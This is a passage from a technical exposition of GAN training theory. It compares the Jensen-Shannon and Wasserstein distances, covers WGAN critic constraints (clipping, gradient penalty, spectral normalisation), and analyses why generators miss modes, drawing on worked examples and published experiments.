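They tested this on a DCGAN they had trained for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data). They froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples looked remarkably good. The gradient of the minimax loss shrank quickly, "in the best case 5 orders of magnitude" after 4,000 discriminator steps. The gradient of the non-saturating loss grew instead and became noisier, and updates that used it made the samples visibly worse.

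This is good evidence that nobody can train an image GAN by following the exact JSD. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which never gives the discriminator thousands of steps against a frozen generator. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) plotted the discriminator's lower bound on the JSD while standard GANs trained. The bound often stayed close to $\log 2$, yet samples from a DCGAN generator still improved. A generator that followed the exact JSD would have had no useful gradient, so the signal must have come from the discriminator's imperfections and the non-saturating loss.

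The previous sections calculated how much a dropped mode adds to the JSD, assuming that the generator matched the remaining modes exactly. If the generator's surface instead lies slightly to one side of the data's, the JSD saturates at $\log 2$ whether the generator reaches every mode or only one. The exact divergence therefore doesn't rank these two generators and can't explain why training ends with one rather than the other.

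### Measuring how far the mass must travel

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the cheapest way of turning one pile into the other. A transport plan $\gamma$ says how much mass moves from each place to each other place. Formally it is a joint distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ in which $x$ has distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ and $y$ has distribution $p_g$. The distance is the average length of the journey under the best plan:

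$$W_1(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues compared the Wasserstein distance with the other measures on two parallel lines. The data are points $(0, Z)$ in the plane, with $Z$ uniform between 0 and 1, so they fill a vertical line segment. The generator produces $(t, Z)$, the same segment moved sideways by $t$, and its only parameter is $t$.

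For every nonzero $t$, the segments have no point in common, so the JSD is $\log 2$ and both KL divergences are infinite. All three drop to zero at $t = 0$, but none has a slope that leads there. The Wasserstein distance is $|t|$, because sliding each point straight across moves it a distance of $|t|$, and no transport plan has a smaller average distance. Its slope leads toward $t = 0$ from any starting point.

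Arjovsky and colleagues generalised the example by showing that, for any feedforward network with smooth activations and ordinary noise inputs, $W_1$ is continuous in the generator's weights and differentiable almost everywhere. This is not guaranteed for the JSD or the KL divergences. They also showed that whenever the JSD between a sequence of distributions and a target shrinks to zero, $W_1$ does too. The converse fails for the parallel lines.

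Adding noise also restores the slope, and Arjovsky and Bottou proposed this first. If both segments are blurred sideways with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they overlap everywhere. The JSD is then about 0.11 when the offset equals $\sigma$. When the offset is ten times $\sigma$, the JSD is 0.693 to three decimal places and almost flat again, so the noise has to be comparable with the gap. They suggested starting with a lot of noise and gradually reducing it. They also warned that the generator's update must use noisy samples, because otherwise the generator can exploit the discriminator's errors on the thin surface where the generator's samples lie, which the discriminator's training does not penalize.

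Unlike the JSD, the Wasserstein distance penalizes a missing mode more the farther away it is. If the generator drops a mode of weight $\varepsilon$ that lies $\Delta$ away from everything else, any transport plan must move mass $\varepsilon$ over that distance, which adds about $\varepsilon\Delta$ to the Wasserstein distance. The same missing mode adds $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\log 2$ to the JSD, however far away it is. Like the forward KL penalty, the Wasserstein penalty has no upper limit, but it grows with $\Delta$ rather than $\Delta^2$.

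### From transport plans to a critic

Searching over transport plans between two distributions of images is not feasible. A second formula for the same distance avoids the search. Under this formula, the discriminator gives each image a score rather than a probability of being real.

A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them, so that its slope never exceeds 1. Take any such $f$ and any transport plan $\gamma$. Then

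$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[f(x)-f(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\|x-y\|.$$

The left side does not depend on the plan, so it can't exceed the cost of the cheapest one. Every 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on $W_1$. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem adds that the best function reaches it:

$$W_1(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[f(x)].$$

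For the parallel lines with $t > 0$, the best function is minus the horizontal coordinate. It averages 0 on the data and $-t$ on the generator's samples, so the difference is $t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the same solution for two single points. Without the limit on the slope, we could multiply this function by a million and get a million times the distance.

Both averages can be estimated from samples, so a neural network can play the part of $f$. Arjovsky and colleagues called this network a critic, because it returns an unrestricted score and not a probability. The objective of the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) is

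$$\min_G \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))].$$

The generator's step raises the critic's average score for generated samples. As with the minimax loss, the critic is at a maximum, so holding it fixed during that step still gives the correct gradient of $W_1$.

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, proved that the best critic, where it is differentiable, has slope 1 all along the straight line between a generated sample and the real point that the best transport plan pairs with it. The critic therefore pushes each sample towards its paired point with the same strength. If the generator has dropped a mode, the plan has to pair some samples with points in that mode, so the critic pushes those samples towards it even though none of them are near it.

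In the earlier example of two equal Gaussian peaks at $\pm 5$, the forward-KL gradient from a typical batch was about $10^{-9}$ when the generator copied the right-hand peak. The best Wasserstein critic in that case is $f(x) = -x$, which pushes every sample to the left with strength 1. This is the strongest argument for using the Wasserstein distance to fix missing modes.

### Three ways to limit the slope

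The argument requires a 1-Lipschitz critic, which an ordinary network is not. Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping, which cuts every weight back to the range from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ after each update. Clipping keeps the critic's slope below some constant $K$, but $K$ depends on the network and is unknown. The critic then estimates at most $K$ times the distance. The unknown factor would not matter by itself, since it only rescales the generator's gradient. But they called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, because a wide range makes the critic slow to reach its optimum and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks.

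Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics also learn very simple functions that ignore the finer structure of the data. They trained critics to their optimum on several toy distributions, using real data plus Gaussian noise in place of a generator's output. A critic this simple may be unable to detect that a mode is missing, for the same reason that the logistic regression in an earlier section could not. Most of the clipped critics' weights ended up at either end of the allowed range. In 12-layer critics, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer for each of three clipping ranges.

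Their alternative was the gradient penalty. It adds to the critic's loss the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

where each $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real sample and a generated one. The penalty encourages a slope of 1 at those points and guarantees nothing elsewhere. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objected that it leaves significant parts of the space unexamined. It also pairs real and generated samples at random, while the theorem about unit slope concerns the pairs in the best transport plan, which is unknown.

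The theorem does not require a slope of 1 everywhere either, so *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposed penalising only slopes above 1. It reported more stable training that was less sensitive to $\lambda$. Gulrajani and colleagues had tried both this version and the two-sided penalty, which also penalises slopes below 1, on 174 architectures. The two-sided penalty did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

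Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) divided each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. They estimated this value at every step, with little computation. If the activation functions never stretch their input, as with the common ReLU, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and neither can the whole network. (For convolutional layers, their calculation is exact only up to a constant factor.) This limit holds everywhere, not only at sampled points. But the layers rarely all stretch the same input by the full amount, so the critic's slope may be well below 1, and its estimate of the Wasserstein distance correspondingly too low.

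### The evidence on mode collapse in 2017

Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that WGANs "drastically reduced" mode dropping, and supported this with experiments and a theoretical argument. As the earlier coin example showed, a generator that trains too long against a fixed discriminator puts all its samples on the points with the highest scores. They reasoned that this cannot happen if the critic is trained to its optimum before every generator step, and that a WGAN can be trained this way because the critic's gradient does not vanish.

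This argument rules out one cause of collapse, but it assumes the critic is optimal and doesn't apply when the distance itself is lowest for a generator that misses modes. The Wasserstein GAN algorithm took five critic steps for each generator step. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) pointed out that a critic can rarely be trained to convergence, and that doing so would lead to overfitting, as with the original discriminator.

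They ran the experiments on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of bedrooms from LSUN, using three generators. The first was a standard DCGAN generator. The second was a DCGAN generator without batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations across each batch) and with the same number of filters in every layer. The third was a fully connected network with four layers. They trained each one as a WGAN and as a standard GAN with the non-saturating loss.

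The standard GAN and the WGAN both produced good samples with the DCGAN generator. With the second generator, the standard GAN failed, and with the third, it produced poor samples and showed significant mode collapse. The WGAN produced usable samples with both. Arjovsky and colleagues reported no evidence of mode collapse in any WGAN experiment.

That is weak evidence about modes because Wasserstein GAN, like f-GAN with its classroom images, relied on inspecting sheets of samples without counting modes. The standard GANs also used the non-saturating loss, so they were not minimising the JSD. The experiment does support the narrower claim that WGANs worked with generators on which standard GANs failed.

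Gulrajani and colleagues tested that claim on a larger scale. They drew 200 random architectures, trained each on small ImageNet photographs with a standard GAN objective and with a gradient-penalised WGAN, and counted a run as successful if its Inception score passed a threshold. (The Inception score uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the samples are.)

| Threshold | Only the WGAN succeeded | Only the standard GAN | Both | Neither |
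|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 88 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 5.0 | 147 | 0 | 42 | 11 |
| 7.0 | 104 | 1 | 5 | 90 |

The advantage is large, although they designed the set of architectures to show where their method works. For equivalent architectures that both methods could train, they described the sample quality as comparable. The scores are a weak measure of missing modes. The standard GANs also had no gradient penalty, so the test does not separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the penalty.

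### A Wasserstein fit can land between the modes

To isolate the distance, we can repeat the exercise of the section on exact fits and minimise it directly with a model that is too simple. Let half of the data lie at $-a$ and half at $+a$, and let the model put all its mass on a single point $m$. Only one transport plan exists, because everything must go to $m$ or come from it:

$$W_1 = \tfrac12|m-a| + \tfrac12|m+a|.$$

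If $m$ lies between the two modes, one distance grows by exactly as much as the other shrinks. $W_1$ therefore equals $a$ for every $m$ from $-a$ to $+a$. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses squared lengths, and here its square is

$$W_2^2 = \tfrac12(m-a)^2 + \tfrac12(m+a)^2 = m^2 + a^2,$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$, where there are no data.

| Position of the model's point | JSD | $W_1$ | $W_2^2$ |
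|---|---|---|---|
| On a mode, $m = a$ | 0.216 | $a$ | $2a^2$ |
| Halfway to the centre, $m = a/2$ | 0.693 | $a$ | $1.25a^2$ |
| At the centre, $m = 0$ | 0.693 | $a$ | $a^2$ |
| Outside the modes, $m = 2a$ | 0.693 | $2a$ | $5a^2$ |

For a single-point model and data with two modes, the JSD is lowest when the point is on a mode, where every sample is realistic, but it has no slope to lead the point there. $W_1$ has a slope outside the modes that leads the point to the nearer one, but it is constant between them. A one-peaked model that minimises a Wasserstein distance can therefore miss both modes, while one that minimises the JSD covers one of them.

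In two dimensions, a generator that puts all its mass at a point between the modes can have a lower $W_1$ than one that puts it all on a single mode, rather than tying with it. If a third of the data lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, $W_1$ is 0.667 for a generator at one corner and 0.577 for a generator at the empty centre.

The same happens in one dimension if the model has some width. Suppose the data again has peaks at $\pm 5$ with standard deviation 1, and the model is a Gaussian whose standard deviation is fixed at 1. $W_1$ is 5.0 if the model copies one peak, but 4.2 if it sits midway between them, where it matches almost no data. The leftward push that looked helpful earlier now moves the model off the peak it had matched and into the gap. A flexible generator could send half its samples to the missing peak and leave the rest in place, but a single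 Gaussian has to move them all together.

If the width is free as well, the best Gaussian under $W_1$ is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 4.85, at a distance of 1.99. This is close to the forward KL fit, which has a standard deviation of 5.10. So $W_1$ favours covering both modes when the model's width can vary, although many samples then fall in the gap between them, as with forward KL.

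Suppose the weights are unequal, with 70% of the data in the mode at $+a$. Then $W_1$ for the single point is lowest at $+a$, the median of the data, so the model fits the larger mode and drops the smaller one, as it does under the JSD. $W_2^2$ is lowest at the mean, $0.4a$, where there is again no data. Replacing the JSD with a Wasserstein distance therefore does not generally prevent missed modes when the model is too simple.

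### Do trained critics measure the distance?

Whether these results apply to a WGAN depends on how well its critic approximates the Wasserstein distance. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, argued that the critic approximates it poorly and that WGANs work because of this.

They first tested the critic on a task easier than real training. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each and computed the exact distance between them, 41.21, by linear programming. Then they trained gradient-penalised critics on the same two sets for 300,000 steps, with many settings. In a WGAN, the critic typically gets ten steps or fewer before the generator changes. A trained critic can exceed the permitted slope, so they divided each estimate by the steepest slope they found. The resulting estimates were about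 ten times too low.

The failure also occurred with data other than images. When a WGAN was trained on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the critic's estimate. For this mixture, a sample of 1,000 points is enough to calculate the true distance accurately.

Some underestimation is unavoidable. *On the approximation of posterior laws in compound loss models* (2026) notes that a restricted family of critics can give at most the Wasserstein distance and need not reach it. But a tenfold gap is too large to ignore if we want to describe a WGAN as minimising that distance.

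In two studies, estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately made the generated images worse. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, studied the c-transform, which computes half of the scores from the critic's other scores and the distances between images in the batch, without having to limit the critic's slope. They found that it estimated the distance more accurately but did not generate the best samples. Stanczuk and colleagues later repeated the comparison on photographs of celebrities with a StyleGAN-like network. The c-transform produced blurry faces even though it tracked the distance between batches very closely, while the gradient penalty produced realistic faces with poor estimates of the distance.

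Part of the explanation is that the distance between two batches differs from the distance between the distributions they come from. Two batches of real photographs come from the same distribution but contain different people, so the distance between them is well above zero. In the triangle example with batches of one point, a perfect generator picks a random corner, which is on average 0.667 from a random real point. A generator that always returns the centre has an average distance of 0.577, so its training loss is lower even though it never produces anything realistic.

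Stanczuk and colleagues found this with real faces. On average, a batch that repeated a single average face was closer to a batch of real photographs, at a distance of 47.91, than another real batch was. A batch of cluster centres was closer still, at 39.44. They proved that if a model may use only $k$ points, $W_1$ is minimised by the geometric $k$-medians of the data, the $k$ centres with the smallest total distance to the data. For $k = 1$, this is the single point of the previous example. In pixel space such centres are blends of many faces, and the samples from the c-transform looked very similar to them.

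Larger batches would help in principle, but the error falls only as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions. For Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that an error of 0.1 would need more than $10^{20}$ samples. They then tried a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, and computed it exactly for each batch without a critic. The faces were still blurry and lacked diversity. They suspected the problem was that the Wasserstein distance compares images pixel by pixel, so a change of lighting can affect the distance more than a change of person.

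Their experiments are convincing evidence against using the batch distance as a loss for images, but less convincing as an explanation of why WGANs work. The generator uses only the critic's slope at each sample, not its estimate of the distance. A critic with a few very steep places gets a low score after division by its steepest slope, but its slope may still point in nearly the right direction almost everywhere.

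Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested the critic's gradient directly, using pairs of distributions for which an optimal critic was known. To build each pair, they started with a 1-Lipschitz function $u$. Its value at a point is found by adding the distance to each of several centres to a constant for that centre, then taking the lowest sum. They then made the second distribution by moving each sample of the first straight down the slope of $u$. This gives an optimal transport plan, with $u$ as an optimal critic, so the true distance and gradient are both known, even for distributions in the space of 64 by 64 face photographs.

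Korotin and colleagues ran the popular methods on these pairs, including the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation. In high dimensions none of them computed $W_1$ accurately, which agrees with Stanczuk and colleagues, but many gave a meaningful approximation of its gradient. A WGAN can therefore move its samples roughly in the direction that reduces the Wasserstein distance even when its estimate of that distance is badly wrong, so the claim that WGANs work *because* they fail is too strong. However, the test used fixed pairs of distributions, while a critic in training has to follow a generator that keeps changing.

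### The slope limit without the Wasserstein distance

Stanczuk and colleagues explained the success of WGANs differently, arguing that limiting the critic's slope helps whatever the loss. They trained a WGAN and a non-saturating GAN on the mixture of eight Gaussians, using discriminators that were 1-Lipschitz by construction, and compared them with a gradient-penalised WGAN and an unconstrained GAN. The samples improved with both losses. They judged this from plots on an easy problem, but the parallel-lines example shows why we should expect the improvement.

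Let the discriminator of the original GAN be $D = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ has a slope of at most 1. The real segment is at 0 and the generated one is at $t$. When the segments are close together, the discriminator can't return 1 on one and 0 on the other, because $f$ can't change by more than $t$ between them. Its best choice is $f = t/2$ on the real segment and $f = -t/2$ on the generated one. If $f$ is a straight line, the gradients that move the generator towards the data are as follows.

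| Offset $t$ | Minimax loss, no slope limit | Minimax loss, slope at most 1 | Non-saturating loss, slope at most 1 | WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1 |

When the discriminator's slope is limited, the minimax loss has a usable gradient unless the segments are far apart, and the non-saturating loss has one at every distance. The segments still do not overlap, so the vanishing gradient in this example comes from combining the JSD with a discriminator whose slope is unlimited.

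Miyato and colleagues had already combined the original loss with a slope limit by applying spectral normalisation to the discriminator. They trained the generators with the non-saturating loss. On CIFAR-10 and two other collections of photographs, they reported images as good as or better than those from earlier methods of stabilising training. Comparing a WGAN with an unconstrained GAN therefore changes both the loss and the slope limit, so if the WGAN keeps more modes, the slope limit may be the reason.

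## Why a generator able to represent every mode can still miss some

Suppose the data have two equal modes, A and B, too far apart to overlap. The generator's samples come in two halves, each shaped like a mode, and it can move each half anywhere. It can therefore fit the data perfectly by placing one half on each mode, but both halves start on A.

The generator's density on A is twice the data's, so the optimal discriminator $D^*$ returns 1/3 everywhere on A. On B, the missing mode, it returns 1, so it correctly identifies every sample there as real. But all the generated samples are on A, where $D^*$ is constant and its gradient is zero, so neither the minimax loss nor the non-saturating loss moves them.

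We can also move one half across the gap by hand and track the divergences. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the modes.

| Position of the moving half | $D^*$ at that half | JSD | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 1/3 | 0.216 | $\Delta/2$ |
| Halfway across the gap | 0 | 0.347 | $\Delta/4$ |
| On B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The JSD rises when the half enters the gap, because those samples now match no data. It stays at 0.347 until the half begins to overlap B, then falls to zero. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily throughout. The collapsed position is therefore a local minimum of the JSD but not of the Wasserstein distance.

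The height of this barrier depends on how many samples cross at once. If a small share $w$ of them enters the gap, the JSD rises by about $0.2w$, so sending 1% across raises it by only 0.002. A noisy training step could easily overcome that. The lack of a gradient to start the samples moving is a larger problem.

*Coulomb GANs* (2017) describes the same situation in words and calls it a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither network can improve by a small change. *GAN* (2024), a paper on training dynamics, explains mode collapse by the vanishing gradient of the previous section, but the gradient vanishes for a different reason here. The supports overlap and the JSD is far below $\log 2$, but the density ratio is constant across A, which makes the gradient vanish under every f-divergence.

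### Two theorems about moving modes

Li, Zhang and Farnia generalised this contrast to $n$ modes in *On Convergence in Wasserstein Distance and f-divergence Minimization Problems*. Their data are an equal mixture of $n$ copies of one shape, with different centres. The model is also an equal mixture of $n$ copies of that shape, and training adjusts only their centres. Unlike the one-peaked models in Li and Farnia's 2023 theorem, this model can fit the data perfectly.

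The theorem about the Wasserstein distance makes these assumptions:

- The space has at least three dimensions, and the shape fits inside a ball of radius $r$.
- The true centres lie in a larger ball, and the model's starting centres are independent, uniformly random points in that ball.
- Gradient descent uses the exact Wasserstein-1 distance, with steps of size at most $nr$.

Each model centre then approaches a different mode with probability at least $1 - C\,r/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest distance between two true centres and $C$ depends only on the dimension and on $n$. With a fixed step size $\alpha$, the centres end up within $\alpha/n$ of the modes. If the steps shrink to zero slowly enough, the centres converge exactly to the modes.

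The proof relies on the optimal transport plan. When the modes are small and far apart, this plan pairs each model component with one data component so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. Each model component's centre then moves straight towards the data component it is paired with, and the pairing never changes. This can fail if another pairing has almost the same average distance, which is unlikely when the starting points are random.

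The guarantee is weak in practice, because the proof gives $C = 6\cdot 2^{2m-1}\sqrt{m}\,(n!)^2$ for $n$ modes in $m$ dimensions. For two modes in three dimensions, $C$ is about 1,330, so the distance between the modes must be more than 1,330 times $r$ for the theorem to apply. For images with thousands of dimensions, the bound is useless, although gradient descent may still work.

The companion theorem covers f-divergences for which $f$ is strictly convex between 0 and 1 and $f(t)/t$ has a finite limit. The density of the shape must tend to zero at infinity. Every model centre starts on a true centre, but at least one true centre has no model centre on it. If the modes are far enough apart, the divergence rises somewhere along every continuous path from this start to the perfect fit, so gradient descent with small steps cannot reach that fit.

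The JSD, reverse KL, squared Hellinger and the softened reverse KL meet these conditions, as they met Li and Farnia's slightly stricter ones. Switching to the non-saturating loss therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Forward KL doesn't meet the conditions. If A and B are Gaussians of variance 1 placed 10 apart, and half of the generator's output moves from A to B, forward KL falls from 24.3 to about 6.2 at the midpoint and then to zero. But, as before, a GAN's generator gets almost no gradient from that slope.

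The two theorems assume different starting points. From a random start with small, separated modes, the JSD would usually be flat at $\log 2$, so descent on it would not begin. A corollary makes the comparison fairer by letting some model centres start on true centres, with at most two on any one of them. With high probability, there is then a path to the perfect fit along which the Wasserstein distance never rises. The proof uses the fact that mass shared by the two distributions cancels out of the Wasserstein distance, leaving only the surplus components and the missing modes.

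Even when a path exists, gradient descent may not follow it. If the two halves in the opening example are Gaussians in exactly the same position, the Wasserstein gradient pushes both equally, so they leave A together. If they stayed identical, they would stall in the gap. But any small difference between them grows, and then one half returns to A while the other continues to B.

### Training from an imposed collapse

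Li, Zhang and Farnia also tested whether real GANs can leave a collapsed state. They trained each GAN for 50 epochs on only one mode, then kept the weights of both networks and trained for another 50 epochs on all the modes in equal proportions.

The simplest dataset consisted of five Gaussians in the plane, one at the origin and four at distance 1 from it, each with standard deviation 0.05. All the GANs learned the central Gaussian in the first phase. In the second phase, the GANs trained with the JSD, reverse KL and squared Hellinger stayed on the central Gaussian, while the WGAN and a GAN with spectral normalisation reached all five Gaussians.

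They repeated the test on four image datasets, each with two clearly different modes:

- handwritten digits from MNIST, half of them with black and white swapped;
- 5,000 ships from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs;
- CelebA faces, half in colour and half in greyscale;
- photographs of churches from LSUN, half in colour and half in greyscale.

A separate classifier counted how many generated images belonged to each mode. The original GAN kept producing only the mode it had learned first, while the WGAN and the spectrally normalised GAN produced both.

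The WGAN's images were noisier, however, and often seemed to blend the two modes. In a further comparison, the researchers measured density, which rates image quality by how close generated samples are to real ones, and coverage, which rates diversity by how many real images have a generated one nearby. They also tried a schedule that starts with the original GAN and gradually tightens the limit on the discriminator's slope.

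| Training | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| JSD with a gradually tightened slope limit | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A coverage of 0.49 is about what we would expect from a generator that produces one of two equal modes well. The WGAN covers far more of the data but produces worse images.

These results seem to support the common claim, which *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) repeats, that WGANs address mode collapse by replacing the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, but limiting the discriminator's slope seems to matter more than the choice between the two losses. The spectrally normalised GAN also escaped, even though it keeps the original type of loss and limits only the discriminator's slope. Li, Zhang and Farnia describe its objective as a hybrid of the JSD and the Wasserstein distance. When they loosened the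 slope limit, the generator produced fewer images from the new mode.

The opening example suggests why. Without a limit, the discriminator can return 1/3 across A and jump to 1 at B, and nothing requires it to slope in between. With a limit, it has to start rising earlier to give B a high value, which can create a slope at the generated samples.

The reported comparisons also omit forward KL. A forward-KL GAN with no slope limit would also have had no gradient on the first mode. If its generator had stayed there too, the JSD's mode-seeking character could not explain the missed modes.

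The test is also limited because its first phase imposed the collapse, by putting the generator on one mode and training the discriminator to match. It shows that the original GAN can fail to recover from such a collapse, but not how often ordinary training, with all the modes in the data from the start, leads to one.

### The same trap under other losses

In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing asked whether the trap is specific to the original loss. They represented the data as $n$ distinct points and the generator's output as $n$ points that can move freely. For each arrangement of the generated points, they calculated the loss against the best continuous discriminator.

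The convexity in the 2014 convergence proof does not rule out local minima here, because a point has to travel through the space between.

A loss is "separable" if it scores each real point and each generated point separately, as the original GAN loss does. Under certain conditions on the loss, every arrangement that puts each generated point on a data point, with at least two on the same one, is a strict local minimum. With $n$ data points and $n$ generated points, there are $n^n - n!$ such arrangements, which is 2 for two data points, 21 for three and almost 10 billion for ten.

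The alternative is a paired loss, which compares the discriminator's output on a real point with its output on a generated one:

$$\min_Y \sup_f \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(f(x_i) - f(y_i)\big), \qquad \text{for example} \quad h(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The points $x_i$ are real, and $Y$ stands for the generated points $y_i$. There is a proof that, for a broad class of concave functions $h$, a path leads from any arrangement of the generated points to the perfect fit without the paired loss ever rising. Huang and colleagues later adopted a paired loss in their 2025 GAN for this reason.

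The table gives the values for two data points. The row for random pairs is an additional calculation, explained below.

| Loss | Both generated points on one data point | One of them moved into the gap | Perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.693 |
| Least squares | −0.167 | −0.125 | −0.250 |
| Hinge | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Paired, with fixed pairs | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.693 |
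| Paired, with random pairs | −0.347 | −0.173 | −0.693 |

Adding $\log 2$ to the first row gives the JSDs of the opening example: 0.216, 0.347 and 0. The least-squares loss has the same kind of barrier, which weakens the claim that the JSD in particular causes the trap.

The hinge loss, which stops rewarding the discriminator once it classifies a point by a sufficient margin, fails one of the conditions of Sun, Fang and Schwing's theorem, although they say the theorem covers it. The condition requires the loss to keep falling as more generated points gather on one data point. Under the hinge loss, the collapsed arrangement is on a plateau instead of in a basin, so there is no barrier to cross but also no slope to follow.

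The paired loss with fixed pairs has the same kind of plateau. One generated point is at the same position as its partner, so it contributes $h(0) = -\log 2$ whatever the discriminator does. The discriminator can already separate the other generated point from its partner perfectly, so moving that point across the gap doesn't change the loss.

This depends on the pairs staying the same. If training pairs real and generated points at random, we average the loss over all pairings. In the collapsed state, half the pairings match a real point with a generated point at the same position. After one generated point moves into the gap, only a quarter do. The loss rises from −0.347 to −0.173, so the barrier returns and is higher than the original GAN's. The theorem is therefore weaker support for using the paired loss in ordinary training, which draws fresh noise for every batch.

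### How training enters and leaves the trap

Sun, Fang and Schwing trained small networks on 100 points in two clusters, around 0 and 4. With the non-saturating version of the original GAN loss, the generated points gathered near 0 for a while. At step 2,800, the discriminator's output was close to 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, as in the opening example, and its loss was near the predicted 0.48. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can get stuck on one mode without being started there.

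In most settings, the original GAN eventually left the collapsed state and found both clusters, but the paired version did so about three times faster. With very narrow networks, the original GAN was still collapsed after 5,000 steps in two of five runs, while the paired version recovered both clusters in all five. Wider networks made both versions faster. The researchers also listed better starting weights, longer training and careful tuning as ways to escape or avoid the collapsed state.

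The original GAN did worse on unequal clusters. When one cluster held two thirds of the data, it collapsed onto that cluster, while the paired version reproduced the proportions. The same happened with images of fives and sevens. Both versions generated equal numbers of each digit when the data contained equal numbers, but when sevens were much more common, the original GAN generated only sevens. A collapsed generator has a lower JSD when the clusters are unequal (0.132, against 0.216 for equal ones), but collapse still doesn't minimize the JSD, which is zero for a perfect fit.

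Without spectral normalisation, the paired loss gave much better image scores on CIFAR-10 than the original loss, but with it the scores were only slightly better. This agrees with the two-phase test, where the slope limit was enough for a GAN with the original type of loss to recover the missing modes.

Training can also lose modes for reasons that do not involve a minimum of the loss. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) gives two toy examples in which the generated samples collapse to a single point. In one, the collapse requires a discriminator whose slope changes abruptly. In the other, it comes from numerical error that builds up when the steps are too large. According to the paper, how collapse occurs in practice "remains a mystery". *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) shows that the discriminator's gradient can become noisier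 when the missing modes are very different from what the generator produces. A partial collapse can therefore make training less stable and recovery harder.

### Discriminators too small to notice

The traps above assume a discriminator that detects every missing mode. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied discriminators with a limited number of parameters, $p$. They proved that such a discriminator cannot reliably tell the full data distribution from a fixed collection of about

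$$\frac{p\,\log p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

images drawn from it, leaving out constants and some further terms inside the logarithm. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that any discriminator of that size can gain. A generator that could produce only those images would therefore do almost as well as a perfect one.

The proof relies on counting discriminators. For one fixed discriminator, the chance that its average output over $m$ random images differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ falls like $e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters has infinitely many settings, but a finite set of them approximates all the others. The size of this set grows exponentially with $p$, and $m$ only has to grow with the logarithm of that size, roughly in proportion to $p$, for all the averages to be accurate at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* identifies this logarithmic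 dependence on the number of discriminators as the crucial feature of such results.

The exact JSD between a continuous data distribution and any finite collection of images, however, is $\log 2$, the maximum. A generator can therefore have the worst possible JSD and still fool every available discriminator. This undermines the claim that a GAN's missing diversity results from minimizing the JSD, because the discriminator may not be measuring the JSD at all.

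The result also applies to WGANs, whose critics are networks of limited size. Extra training images would not help, because the limitation comes from the discriminator's capacity. The theorem needs a small modification to cover the original loss, so that the logarithms stay bounded.

The theorem is much less informative about large missing modes. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even $p/\varepsilon^2$ alone is 100 million images. A random collection of that size would include every common mode, such as all ten digits, many times over. The theorem shows that a discriminator can fail to detect that a generator produces only a finite set of images or misses some very rare modes. It does not explain a generator that draws only sixes. To miss that failure, the discriminator would have to lack the function that recognises the missing digits, like the logistic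 regression that could detect only a difference in means.

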